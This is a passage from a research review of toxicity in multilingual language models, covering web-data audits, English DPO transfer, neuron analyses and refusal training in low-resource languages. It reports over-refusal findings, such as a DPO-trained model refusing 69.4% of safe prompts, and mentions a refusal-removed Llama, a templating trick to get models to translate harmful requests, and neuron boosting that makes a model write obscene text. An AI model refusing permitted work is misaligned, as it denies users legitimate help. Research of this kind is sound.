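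A second possibility is that comments and forum threads make up more of the text in languages where few people publish edited articles, but the evidence for the smallest languages suggests otherwise. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of their 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Kudugunta and colleagues noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 languages. Religious text may give a model an odd style, but it is an unlikely source of insults.

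Language identifiers may exaggerate this pattern. Penedo and colleagues point out that the Bible is often the only clean text available for training an identifier in a small language. The identifier may then recognise scripture easily but miss the way people write online. If so, informal text exists but is either left out of the collection or labelled as another language.

The question is more open for mid-sized languages such as Indonesian. Burchell and colleagues set their software to leave out page comments, so comments shouldn't add much toxicity to a model trained on their collection. They also used a classifier to label documents by genre, and it labeled 6.5% of the English documents as interactive discussion. The same labels exist for many other languages, so researchers could check whether discussion makes up a larger share of the collection in languages with less text. The classifier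 is less accurate in languages it wasn't trained on, so small differences would be hard to detect.

Repetition is a third route, because a spam site that would be a tiny share of billions of English pages could make up much of a small collection. In the Old English data, Kudugunta and colleagues found one document that just repeated the address of a footwear site. Removing duplicates deals with much of this problem, and it can be stricter for smaller languages than for English. Oepen and colleagues removed near-identical documents across all their crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, where they did so only within each crawl to save computing time. But removing duplicates doesn't remove a site with thousands of different bad pages.

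Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on text from before and after duplicates were removed. The benefit of removing duplicates varied between languages, with no clear link to how much data a language had. They measured skills such as reading comprehension but did not measure toxicity.

### Why the share of toxic text is hard to estimate

Nobody can read a whole web collection, so researchers who want to know how much of it is toxic need a detector. Let $p$ be the true share of toxic pages, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $e$ the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags. The share of pages it flags is

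$$f = ps + (1-p)e$$

When toxic pages are rare, most of the pages are harmless, so even a small $e$ can outweigh everything the detector gets right. In this constructed example, 0.5% of pages are toxic in every row:

| Detector | Toxic pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Share of all pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 0.5% | 0.90% |
| Small language, confused by harmless words | 50% | 2% | 2.24% |
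| Small language, misses slang | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20% |

The small language looks either more than twice as toxic as English or less than a quarter as toxic, depending on how its detector fails. To correct for this, researchers need to measure $s$ and $e$ in that language, which requires labelled examples that small languages usually lack.

Kudugunta and colleagues ran into the first kind of failure when they applied toxicity word lists to translated sentence pairs. Their method flags a pair when a listed word appears on one side with no counterpart on the other. In 40 languages, it flagged more than 3% of the documents. It found a lot of pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most of the others it flagged harmless words that look like offensive ones. The lists for languages including Indonesian and Urdu contained words such as "mercy" and "purity", so they also flagged translations of the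 Qur'an.

The lists also differ in length. According to *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), one set of toxic word lists for 15 languages has 140,517 entries for Russian and 15,629 for Tatar, the second-longest list. A search with these lists would tend to find more toxicity in Russian simply because it looks for more words. The same problem affects searches like the one in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which looks for slurs and curses in the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2. Such searches can help developers find bad pages, but their match counts can't be compared fairly between languages.

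Human readers avoid these errors but need large samples. To reliably tell a language where 1% of documents are toxic from one where 2% are, they would have to read about 2,300 documents in each, more than twice the largest sample in any of these audits.

Even for a language with plenty of text, automatic and human counts can disagree. Jain and colleagues searched the Swedish part of mC4 with Perspective API and found a toxicity rate below 0.01%. Volunteers working with Kreutzer and colleagues read about 100 Swedish lines from the same collection and marked two as pornographic. The first count covers documents and the second covers single lines, and an advertisement for pornography may use no rude words. Still, the rates differ by a factor of about 200, so a very low score from Perspective API doesn't prove that a collection contains almost no pornography.

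### Linking the text to model output

The strongest evidence that noisy text harms a model concerns how well the model handles a language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of usable text in 21 languages with the quality of a model's translations from those languages into English. Languages with cleaner text had better translations (a rank correlation of 0.44), although the amount of text correlated more strongly with quality (0.66). If noise increases toxicity at all, it may do so indirectly, by leaving the model with a weaker command of the language.

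The direct link from toxic web text to toxic output is well supported in English, where Gehman and colleagues changed GPT-2's output by changing the text they trained it on. To apply it to smaller languages, we would have to assume that their web text contains more abuse than English web text, which the audits don't generally support, and that the abuse is actually written in those languages.

Oepen and colleagues trained separate models for nine languages, including Czech, using the same setup on four different web collections, so a better test would not require training new models. Researchers could give the Czech models the same harmless prompts, score the continuations for toxicity, and have Czech speakers count the abusive pages in a large sample from each collection. If the models trained on more abusive text also wrote more toxic Czech, that would support a link between the two. If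 the models were equally toxic even though the collections clearly differed in how much abuse they contained, abusive web text would be a much less likely cause.

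## Does safety tuning in English reduce toxicity in other languages?

Tuning a model to avoid toxic text in English usually makes it less toxic in other languages too. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach tuned six models on English data alone, and average toxicity across 17 languages fell by 57% to 77%. This weakens the claim that models are toxic in other languages because developers lack preference data in those languages. But the tuning helped less in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and English-only tuning can also make a model answer in the wrong language.

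### How DPO teaches a model to avoid toxic text

The training data contained 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation marked as preferred and a toxic one marked as rejected. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) used the same data and report in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* that the prompts come from Wikipedia text. In one example, a passage about a song's chart positions continues either politely or with a swear word. The data therefore train a model against turning crude after a harmless opening, which is close to unprompted toxicity.

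DPO trains the model on these pairs while comparing it with a frozen copy from before tuning. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred continuation and $y_l$ the rejected one. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss that training tries to reduce as

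$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first fraction grows when the model becomes more likely to write the polite continuation than it was before tuning, and the second shrinks when the model becomes less likely to write the toxic one. Both changes reduce the loss. The constant $\beta$, which Li, Yong and Bach set to 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change brings the loss close to zero.

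Before tuning, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$. Suppose both continuations have 20 tokens and tuning triples the odds in favour of the polite one at each token. The value inside the brackets becomes $0.1\times 20\times\ln 3=2.2$. Since $\sigma(2.2)=0.9$, the loss falls to about 0.11.

### Toxicity fell in all six models

To test the models, Li, Yong and Bach used toxic prompts from RTP-LX in 17 languages, including English. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective API scored them. These are the averages over all the languages:

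| Model | Toxicity probability, before | After | Average toxicity, before | After | Reduction in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 | 77% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 | 73% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 | 66% |
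| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 | 59% |

English makes up only one seventeenth of each average, so it can't account for much of the improvement. The result also holds for the two Llama models, whose pretraining data was mostly English.

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers tuned them differently. They updated every parameter of mGPT and BLOOM 1.7B, but to save memory they tuned the others with QLoRA, which trains less than 2% of the parameters. When they used QLoRA on BLOOM 1.7B, it stayed more toxic than the fully tuned version.

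The tuned models often treat an abusive prompt as a quotation. After an English prompt that threatens to kill gay people, the original mGPT continued the threat, while the tuned version continued with a bland statement attributed to a woman quoted in a press release. This is a sensible way to continue a toxic prompt, but tuning could change toxicity by a quite different amount when the prompt is harmless.

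### Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least

In mGPT, expected maximum toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li, Yong and Bach point out that these last four languages also have the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

Hindi and Czech also stood out for highly toxic output in PolygloToxicityPrompts. Poor transfer from English tuning could explain both results, including the Czech one, which the filtering explanation didn't fit. This explanation is tentative because the two studies tested different models.

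The scorer's errors could also have affected this ranking. It inflates German scores, which makes the percentage reduction look too small. German still had one of the largest reductions, so the true reduction is probably even larger. The small reduction in Hindi is less certain, because if the scorer misses many Hindi insults, it will record less toxicity before tuning, leaving the scores less room to fall.

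### What the tuning costs

The tuned models wrote slightly less fluent text. The perplexity of their text, which measures how badly a second model predicts it, rose by between 13% (BLOOM 7.1B) and 37% (BLOOM 1.7B). Higher perplexity usually means less natural writing, but some of this increase may be harmless. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, and after an abusive opening, more abuse is often the most predictable continuation. A model that changes the subject will therefore have higher perplexity even if its grammar is perfect.

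Some models' continuations also became more repetitive. The share of distinct words fell from 0.51 to 0.43 for Aya-23 but barely changed for the two BLOOM models.

The researchers checked general ability in only one model, BLOOM 7.1B, with three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, and most rose slightly. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the model scored only 27% to 29% before tuning. Guessing would give 25%, so tuning could hardly have lowered those scores.

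### Why English tuning works in other languages

Li, Yong and Bach looked for the cause inside mGPT. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer updates. One part of each layer, the feed-forward layer, contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which detects a pattern, and a value vector, which the layer adds to the token's representation when the pattern is present. For an incoming representation $x$, the update is

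$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=g(k_j\cdot x)$$

Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value vectors of neuron $j$, and $a_j$ is its activation. The function $g$ lets large positive values through and keeps negative ones near zero. The more closely $x$ matches the key, the more of the value vector the layer adds, which makes particular words more likely to come next.

To find the neurons responsible for toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier on mGPT's representations of English comments labelled toxic or harmless, which gave them a direction for toxicity in the model's vector space. They picked the 100 value vectors closest to that direction, then kept the 36 whose neurons were active, on average, while mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

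Many of these value vectors promote related words in several languages at once. One raises the probability of "sex" and its equivalents in Spanish, Russian and Arabic. The labels are rough, since the researchers could not identify a theme for 16 of the 36 vectors, and another promotes mostly exclamations.

Changing the neurons' activations directly is a stronger test of whether they cause toxic output. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons, out of 196,608 such neurons in mGPT, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of only four made the model continue the harmless opening "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

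The same neurons were also active after toxic prompts in many of the other languages. If a model represents a Spanish insult much like its English translation, both will activate the same neurons. English tuning reduced these activations in all 17 languages. Li, Yong and Bach were extending earlier work by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text but stops it from activating the neurons responsible. Later training could therefore bring the toxicity back.

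This method can't find neurons that respond only to Hindi, because the researchers chose all 36 using English text. Such neurons might explain why Hindi improved less. The researchers also tested just one small model.

### Do newer models share toxic neurons across languages?

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) supports the idea in part. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, to look for features linked to toxicity. Some of these features are shared across languages, mostly in the middle layers, and features found in English are also useful in other languages. But the overlap is largest among European languages and much smaller between distant ones. This matches mGPT, where the Romance and Germanic languages improved most.

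*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found less sharing between languages among neurons that encode stereotypes. In three models, only 7% to 31% of these neurons were shared between any two of the four languages tested. If each language's set held 1% of a model's neurons, two random sets would overlap by only about 1%, so even 7% would be well above chance. Stereotypes also differ more between cultures than obscenity does, so these results don't contradict the findings for toxicity.

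*SEDATE* (Basu, Das et al., 2026) looked for neurons that respond to "aggressive" text in all seven languages studied. Suppressing the shared neurons and steering the model towards harmless text made its answers safer in those languages and in four others. However, the aggressive examples were dangerous requests, which need not be rude, and the system gives a fixed refusal when the other steps fail. The results are therefore better evidence about refusing dangerous requests than about insults.

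### Can the effect be predicted?

If English safety tuning works through shared representations, it should work best in languages that the model represents much like English. Li, Yong and Bach tested this with 200 toxic prompts available in every language they studied. For each Korean prompt, for example, they checked whether the English sentence with the most similar representation was its translation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of correct matches, averaged over the model's layers.

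Languages with higher retrieval accuracy improved more. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2. Retrieval accuracy therefore accounts for about a third to three-fifths of the differences in improvement between languages. It may not be the cause, because the languages that match English best in retrieval also tend to use the Latin alphabet, belong to related families and have plenty of training text.

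Neplenbroek and colleagues compared several possible predictors in newer models and concluded that the amount of pretraining data works better. Since most developers don't publish that amount, they used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. As a measure of similarity to English, they averaged how closely each model's representations of translated sentences matched. In the table, a positive correlation means that toxicity fell more in languages with more data or greater similarity:

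| Model | Share of Common Crawl | Similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | -0.04 | -0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.44 | -0.08 |

The amount of data is the more consistent predictor, but not a strong one. It fails for both Aya models, and similarity predicts slightly better for the Gemma base model. The researchers report significant correlations for the four other models. With one value for each of 16 languages, a correlation of 0.40 would arise by chance about one time in eight, so they presumably used several values per language.

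The two studies also got different results for Dutch, which was among the languages that improved most in mGPT but improved little in the newer models. Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Dutch. Another possible reason is that they measured the drop in points instead of as a percentage, and a language that starts with a low score can't drop by as many points.

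The two predictors probably overlap, since a model that has seen more of a language usually represents it better. All the preference data was in English, so the amount in each of the other languages can't explain these differences.

### Other models improve, but some switch language

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether English tuning still helps models that already have instruction tuning. They tried three approaches on four models. DPO used the same pairs as before. The other two were supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains the model to imitate good examples. One used the preferred continuations from the DPO data, and the other used about 95,000 non-toxic English comments. The table gives expected maximum toxicity on RTP-LX, averaged over the languages other than English:

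| Model | Before | Non-toxic comments | Preferred continuations only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

DPO reduced toxicity by about 40% in the Aya models and 37% in Llama 3.1, but only by about 11% in Gemma. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's starting score as 0.481, which would make the reduction 8%.) Training the models only to imitate the preferred, clean continuations made all four more toxic. DPO used the same preferred continuations, so the difference must come from the rejected ones. A model apparently has to learn what to avoid as well as see polite text.

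The researchers conclude that whenever the tuning reduced toxicity in other languages, some aspect of the writing got worse. Llama 3.1 became less likely to answer in the language of the prompt. In one example, it continued a German prompt in toxic German before tuning and in harmless English afterward. The Aya models still answered in the language of the prompt but wrote less fluently.

Models switching to English does not explain the lower toxicity scores, because the researchers counted only text in the language of the prompt. Including text in other languages hardly changed the results. However, a polite answer in English is still a problem for a user who wrote in Czech.

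### Did instruction tuning favour English?

The same study offers another way to test whether missing preference data causes the gap. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured five base models and the instruction-tuned versions that their developers had released. If ordinary tuning worked mainly in English, the other languages should look worse relative to English afterwards. These are their scores for expected maximum toxicity:

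| Model | English, base | English, tuned | Other languages, base | Other languages, tuned | Others divided by English, base | Others divided by English, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.555 | 0.398 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.737 | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.481 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.756 | 0.675 | 0.579 | 0.488 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.693 | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.539 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
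| Mistral 7B (version 0.3) | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.483 | 0.471 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The ratio rose clearly only in Llama 3.1. It fell in two models and barely changed in the other two. The rise in Llama 3.1 is surprising because Meta tuned it in eight languages, while Llama 3 had much less multilingual training.

All ten models were also more toxic in English than in the other languages on average. Because the prompts are toxic and the scores aren't fully comparable between languages, this doesn't mean that English speakers see more abuse in ordinary use. Comparing the ratios before and after tuning avoids much of the comparability problem.

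PolygloToxicityPrompts conflicts with these results. In all three pairs of models it compared, tuning reduced toxicity less in Italian than in a group of languages that included English. The studies used different prompts and metrics, and Llama 3 and Mistral often answered in the wrong language, which leaves less text to score. Ordinary tuning probably favours English in some models, but this isn't a general rule.

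### Results from 2025 and 2026

Krasnodębska and colleagues come closest to a recent replication. In one setup, they took their version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed and trained it with DPO on 2,889 English examples of refusals. On RTP-LX, unsafe responses fell from 18.1% to 1.0% on average across 12 European languages. On the eight languages they tested from PolygloToxicityPrompts, the rate fell from 19.3% to 3.0%. Training on all 12 languages instead gave 2.2% and 3.0%, so adding the other languages did not help on either test.

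However, after English-only tuning, the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. On a separate test with harmful requests, the share of answers in the user's language fell from 84% to 47% across Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. In Slovak it was 23%. If the model also switched to English on the toxicity tests, the low toxicity rates would partly reflect safe English answers. The 70B model answered in the user's language almost every time, so the problem may mainly affect smaller models.

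After English-only tuning, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 9% of the dangerous requests in those six languages, compared with 1% in English and five other widely spoken languages. Refusal therefore transferred less completely than the toxicity results suggest, although the researchers did not report toxicity for the 70B model.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points to a possible reason. It found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly linked to the internal representations that a model uses for safety in English. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that neurons involved in refusing English requests also respond to translated ones. Both findings can be true if the links exist but are weaker in languages with little data. Both papers studied harmful requests, so they support this explanation for unprompted toxicity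 only by analogy.

Other methods transfer less well than DPO. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on 300 neutral sentences in one language. Training on English sentences slightly raised Aya Expanse 8B's average toxicity across seven languages, from 0.23 to 0.25, almost entirely because of a large increase in Russian. Training on German and Spanish sentences reduced it to 0.14 and 0.13. The researchers link successful transfer to similar scripts and to the amount of pretraining data, but English has both advantages and training on it still failed. The method is a more likely reason for the failure, since training models to imitate clean English text also failed for Neplenbroek and colleagues.

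*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested a more targeted approach, which directly changes the parts of a model linked to harmful answers. Edits made with English data mostly failed when the researchers translated the harmful requests into other languages. One combination, Qwen2-7B edited with a method called DINM, worked better across languages.

Safety tuning may also make models less useful in other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) asked models with and without safety tuning harmless questions that sound dangerous, and had a judge compare the answers. In most of the five other languages it tested, including Arabic, Korean and Thai, the judge preferred the answers from models without safety tuning more often than in English. A model that refuses harmless questions will look safe on a toxicity test, so researchers should measure both toxicity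 and usefulness.

### Does every language need its own preference data?

The evidence suggests that safety tuning in English reduces toxicity across the 17 languages that Perspective API covers. Training on English preference pairs alone cut average toxicity by more than half in all six models that Li, Yong and Bach tested, and DPO also reduced toxicity in all four instruction-tuned models that Neplenbroek and colleagues used. Both studies compared each language with itself before and after tuning, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain such large reductions.

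Safety tuning in English can reduce toxicity in every language and still create a gap between them. Suppose a base model has an average toxicity of 0.20 in both Spanish and Hindi. If English tuning reduces it by 75% in Spanish and 50% in Hindi, the model ends up at 0.05 in Spanish and 0.10 in Hindi, so it is now twice as toxic in Hindi as in Spanish. Preference data in Hindi might close this gap. More Hindi text in pretraining might also close it, if it brought the model's representations of Hindi closer to those of English.

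The case for separate safety data is probably strongest in languages with little pretraining text, such as Zulu, which the toxicity scorer doesn't support. Li, Yong and Bach also didn't check how well English tuning reduces insults specific to one culture, which have no English equivalent for the model to learn from.

Neplenbroek and colleagues still recommend tuning in each language, mainly because English tuning can damage the model's writing. That is a good reason to collect some data in other languages, but not the one people usually give. A small set of ordinary, harmless examples might be enough to keep a model answering in Czech, even if it learned from English data to avoid insults.

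## Does preference and refusal data in the other language close the gap?

Refusal data in many languages has made several models much better at declining harmful requests outside English. It did not close the gap for Llama 2 in five languages with very little text, and it doesn't reliably make a model less rude when responding to harmless requests. Examples that contrast toxic with harmless text look more useful against unprompted toxicity, even when machine-translated.

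### How little data there is

Counts of safety data by language are mostly indirect. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues selected 50 of about 1,500 papers. They name a shortage of preference data written in the language itself as one cause of weaker safety, but count studies rather than training examples. They describe only three benchmarks for African languages.

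*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that languages other than English made up 3% of the examples Meta used for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3. Pozzobon and colleagues looked for comments in each language that people had written and labelled as toxic or harmless. They used between 1,637 and 3,358 toxic comments each for Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, and had none for Arabic, Hindi or Korean. Earlier English studies had used over a million comments from a single dataset, so they cut the English set to 13,500 to make the comparison fair.

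Developers can now generate preference and refusal data in other languages in bulk. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 2,500 harmful English requests into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers first had a model replace the harmful words with a labelled gap, such as "illicit substance". The model then translated the template and filled the gap in the new language, sometimes with local names. The researchers also had gaps filled with safe words to produce harmless prompts with nearly the same wording.

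Each request has up to 15 harmful variants per language, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Speakers who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Requests that people wrote in Hausa or Urdu are still scarce.

### Llama 2 learned less from translated data in low-resource languages

If a shortage of safety data causes the gap, giving a model equal amounts in every language should close it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *The Language Barrier*. They machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English preference dataset from Anthropic, and trained the model on all the versions together. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a language of Kenya.

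They tested the models on deliberately harmful requests, so their results concern refusal, not rudeness. GPT-4 classified each answer as harmful, a refusal or irrelevant. The harmful rate in the table is the share of harmful answers after excluding irrelevant ones.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
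| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned on English | 65.6% | 81.6% | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuned on Kamba | 74.8% | 81.0% | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |

The gap was small in the base model and opened during tuning, as the data-shortage explanation predicts. But balanced data didn't prevent it. Fine-tuning on all ten languages lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource group and 9.8 in the other. (The paper prints 23.0 for the first figure. All three of its high-resource reductions are 3.0 points too large, as if the researchers had subtracted from the low-resource starting value of 80.4%.)

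The translated data still helped. Fine-tuning on all ten languages instead of English alone lowered the low-resource rate from 81.6% to 70.6% and narrowed the gap slightly. The combined dataset was presumably also about ten times as large, so the extra examples may have mattered as much as the extra languages.

### The reward model was guessing

For the reinforcement learning stage, Shen and colleagues trained a multilingual reward model, which gives each answer a score $R$. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

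$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\right)$$

As in the DPO loss, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

The reward model picked the preferred answer in 63.3% of the high-resource pairs but only 49.4% of the low-resource pairs, about the same as guessing at random. Adding training examples designed to make its scores more consistent raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. In the low-resource languages, the language model was therefore learning from scores that contained almost no information about which answer was safer.

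Reinforcement learning undid 7.4 of the 9.8 points that fine-tuning had gained in those languages. It also undid 8.6 of the 20.0 points gained in the high-resource languages, where the reward model did better than chance. Random scores therefore can't be the only reason this stage failed.

### Most low-resource answers were irrelevant

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which were common. The base model's answers were irrelevant 67% of the time in the high-resource languages and 75% of the time in the low-resource ones. For Meta's chat version, the figures were 9% and 63%. The low-resource rates therefore describe only the minority of answers in which the model addressed the request.

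Multiplying each language's harmful rate by its share of relevant answers gives harmful answers as a share of all answers:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 20% |
| Meta's own chat version | 32% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned on all ten languages | 22% | 20% |

By this count, harmful answers were more common in the high-resource languages in all three versions. This doesn't make the model safe in Igbo, where it mostly failed to give a usable answer of any kind. But the measured gap depends heavily on how researchers treat nonsense. The same choice affects toxicity measurements, because a toxicity scorer usually gives harmless nonsense a low score, which counts as a success.

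### Does the cause lie in pretraining?

Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably goes back to pretraining, when the model saw too little text in these languages to learn from safety data later. They point to the gap that remained after balanced tuning and to the reward model's failure. Tuning on Kamba also did not help in Kamba, where the harmful rate went from 74% to 75%.

Bad translation could explain all three results. Shen and colleagues used the same model to translate the training data, the test requests and the answers back into English. If it garbled both answers in a Kamba pair, nobody could tell which was better, and even a reward model that handled Kamba perfectly would score about 50%. The researchers acknowledge that translation added noise, and they couldn't afford a high-quality human evaluation. They could have checked the training data by asking Kamba speakers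 to choose the better answer in a sample of pairs. If the speakers also did no better than chance, the problem would be in the data.

The researchers tested their explanation more directly with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. After ALMA was fine-tuned on all ten languages, its harmful rate was 55.0% in the high-resource group and 68.2% in the low-resource group. Both figures are 2.4 points lower than for ordinary Llama 2, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If a lack of pretraining text caused the gap, we would expect the extra text to help the low-resource languages more.

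This result doesn't refute the explanation either. Shen and colleagues say that ALMA's extra training included low-resource languages, but they don't say how much of it was in the five they tested. Pretraining remains a plausible cause, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

### Refusal data worked in Aya-101 and in Singlish

Aya-101 had a much better start than Llama 2 because its developers built it on a model that Google had pretrained on about 100 languages. To create refusals, they gave an early version of Aya-101 harmful requests with an instruction to decline them. They then trained the final model on the requests and refusals, without the instruction, using 1,360 requests per language.

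Human evaluators in English, Arabic and Hindi judged 89–90% of the original model's answers to such requests harmful. After the training, this fell to between 4% and 11%, with the highest rate in Hindi. GPT-4 rated answers in more languages and classified about 1% of the trained model's answers as harmful in English and 10% in Scottish Gaelic. The remaining gap was far smaller than the one in Llama 2.

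This fits the pretraining explanation, but translation quality could also account for it. The team took the requests for about a dozen languages, including Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, from a set made with Google Translate. Earlier work had rated Google Translate well above the system that Shen and colleagues used. The team also didn't train a version on English refusals alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the other languages.

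Lim and colleagues took their prompts from real posts on a Singapore forum and Reddit. The posts were in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Their model was SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages. Half of the 25,000 training prompts were unsafe, and GPT-4o wrote refusals for those.

The researchers compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. They used each method alone and after supervised fine-tuning:

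| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

The paper's abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, a figure Lemofouet and colleagues repeat in their review. But the abstract's best-performing model, trained with fine-tuning and KTO, reduced toxic answers from 50.5% to 8.7%, or by 83%. Toxicity fell mainly because the model stopped answering, refusing 99.6% of the unsafe prompts. At least 8.3% of its answers must therefore have counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because a refusal repeated the user's slur or the classifier reacted to the subject.

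The DPO data contained only unsafe prompts with a refusal as the preferred answer, and the model trained on it alone refused 69.4% of safe prompts. When the researchers removed the safe prompts from the KTO data, the KTO model's false refusals rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. Including safe prompts in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and KTO. Like the Aya team, Lim and colleagues did not compare against English data, and Singlish is close enough to English that such data might have worked well.

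### Fewer harmful answers, but not always less toxicity

Neuwinger and colleagues measured refusals and toxicity in the same models. They fine-tuned each model on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, mixed with general instructions, and then used DPO on the model's own answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each instruction-tuned model answered, across 60 languages, and its result on PolyTox, apparently their name for PolygloToxicityPrompts. Lower is better on both measures.

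| Model | Harmful answers, before | After fine-tuning and DPO | PolyTox, before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers by the end of training, but toxicity fell in two and rose in two. Llama 3.1 answered about an eighth as many harmful requests as before, yet its toxicity result rose from 4.4 to 6.1. A large improvement in refusing therefore doesn't necessarily reduce toxicity. Similarly, Aya's safety-trained model was no less toxic than the original on harmless prompts. The toxicity changes in the four models are small and pool all languages, so they don't show whether the gap between languages grew.

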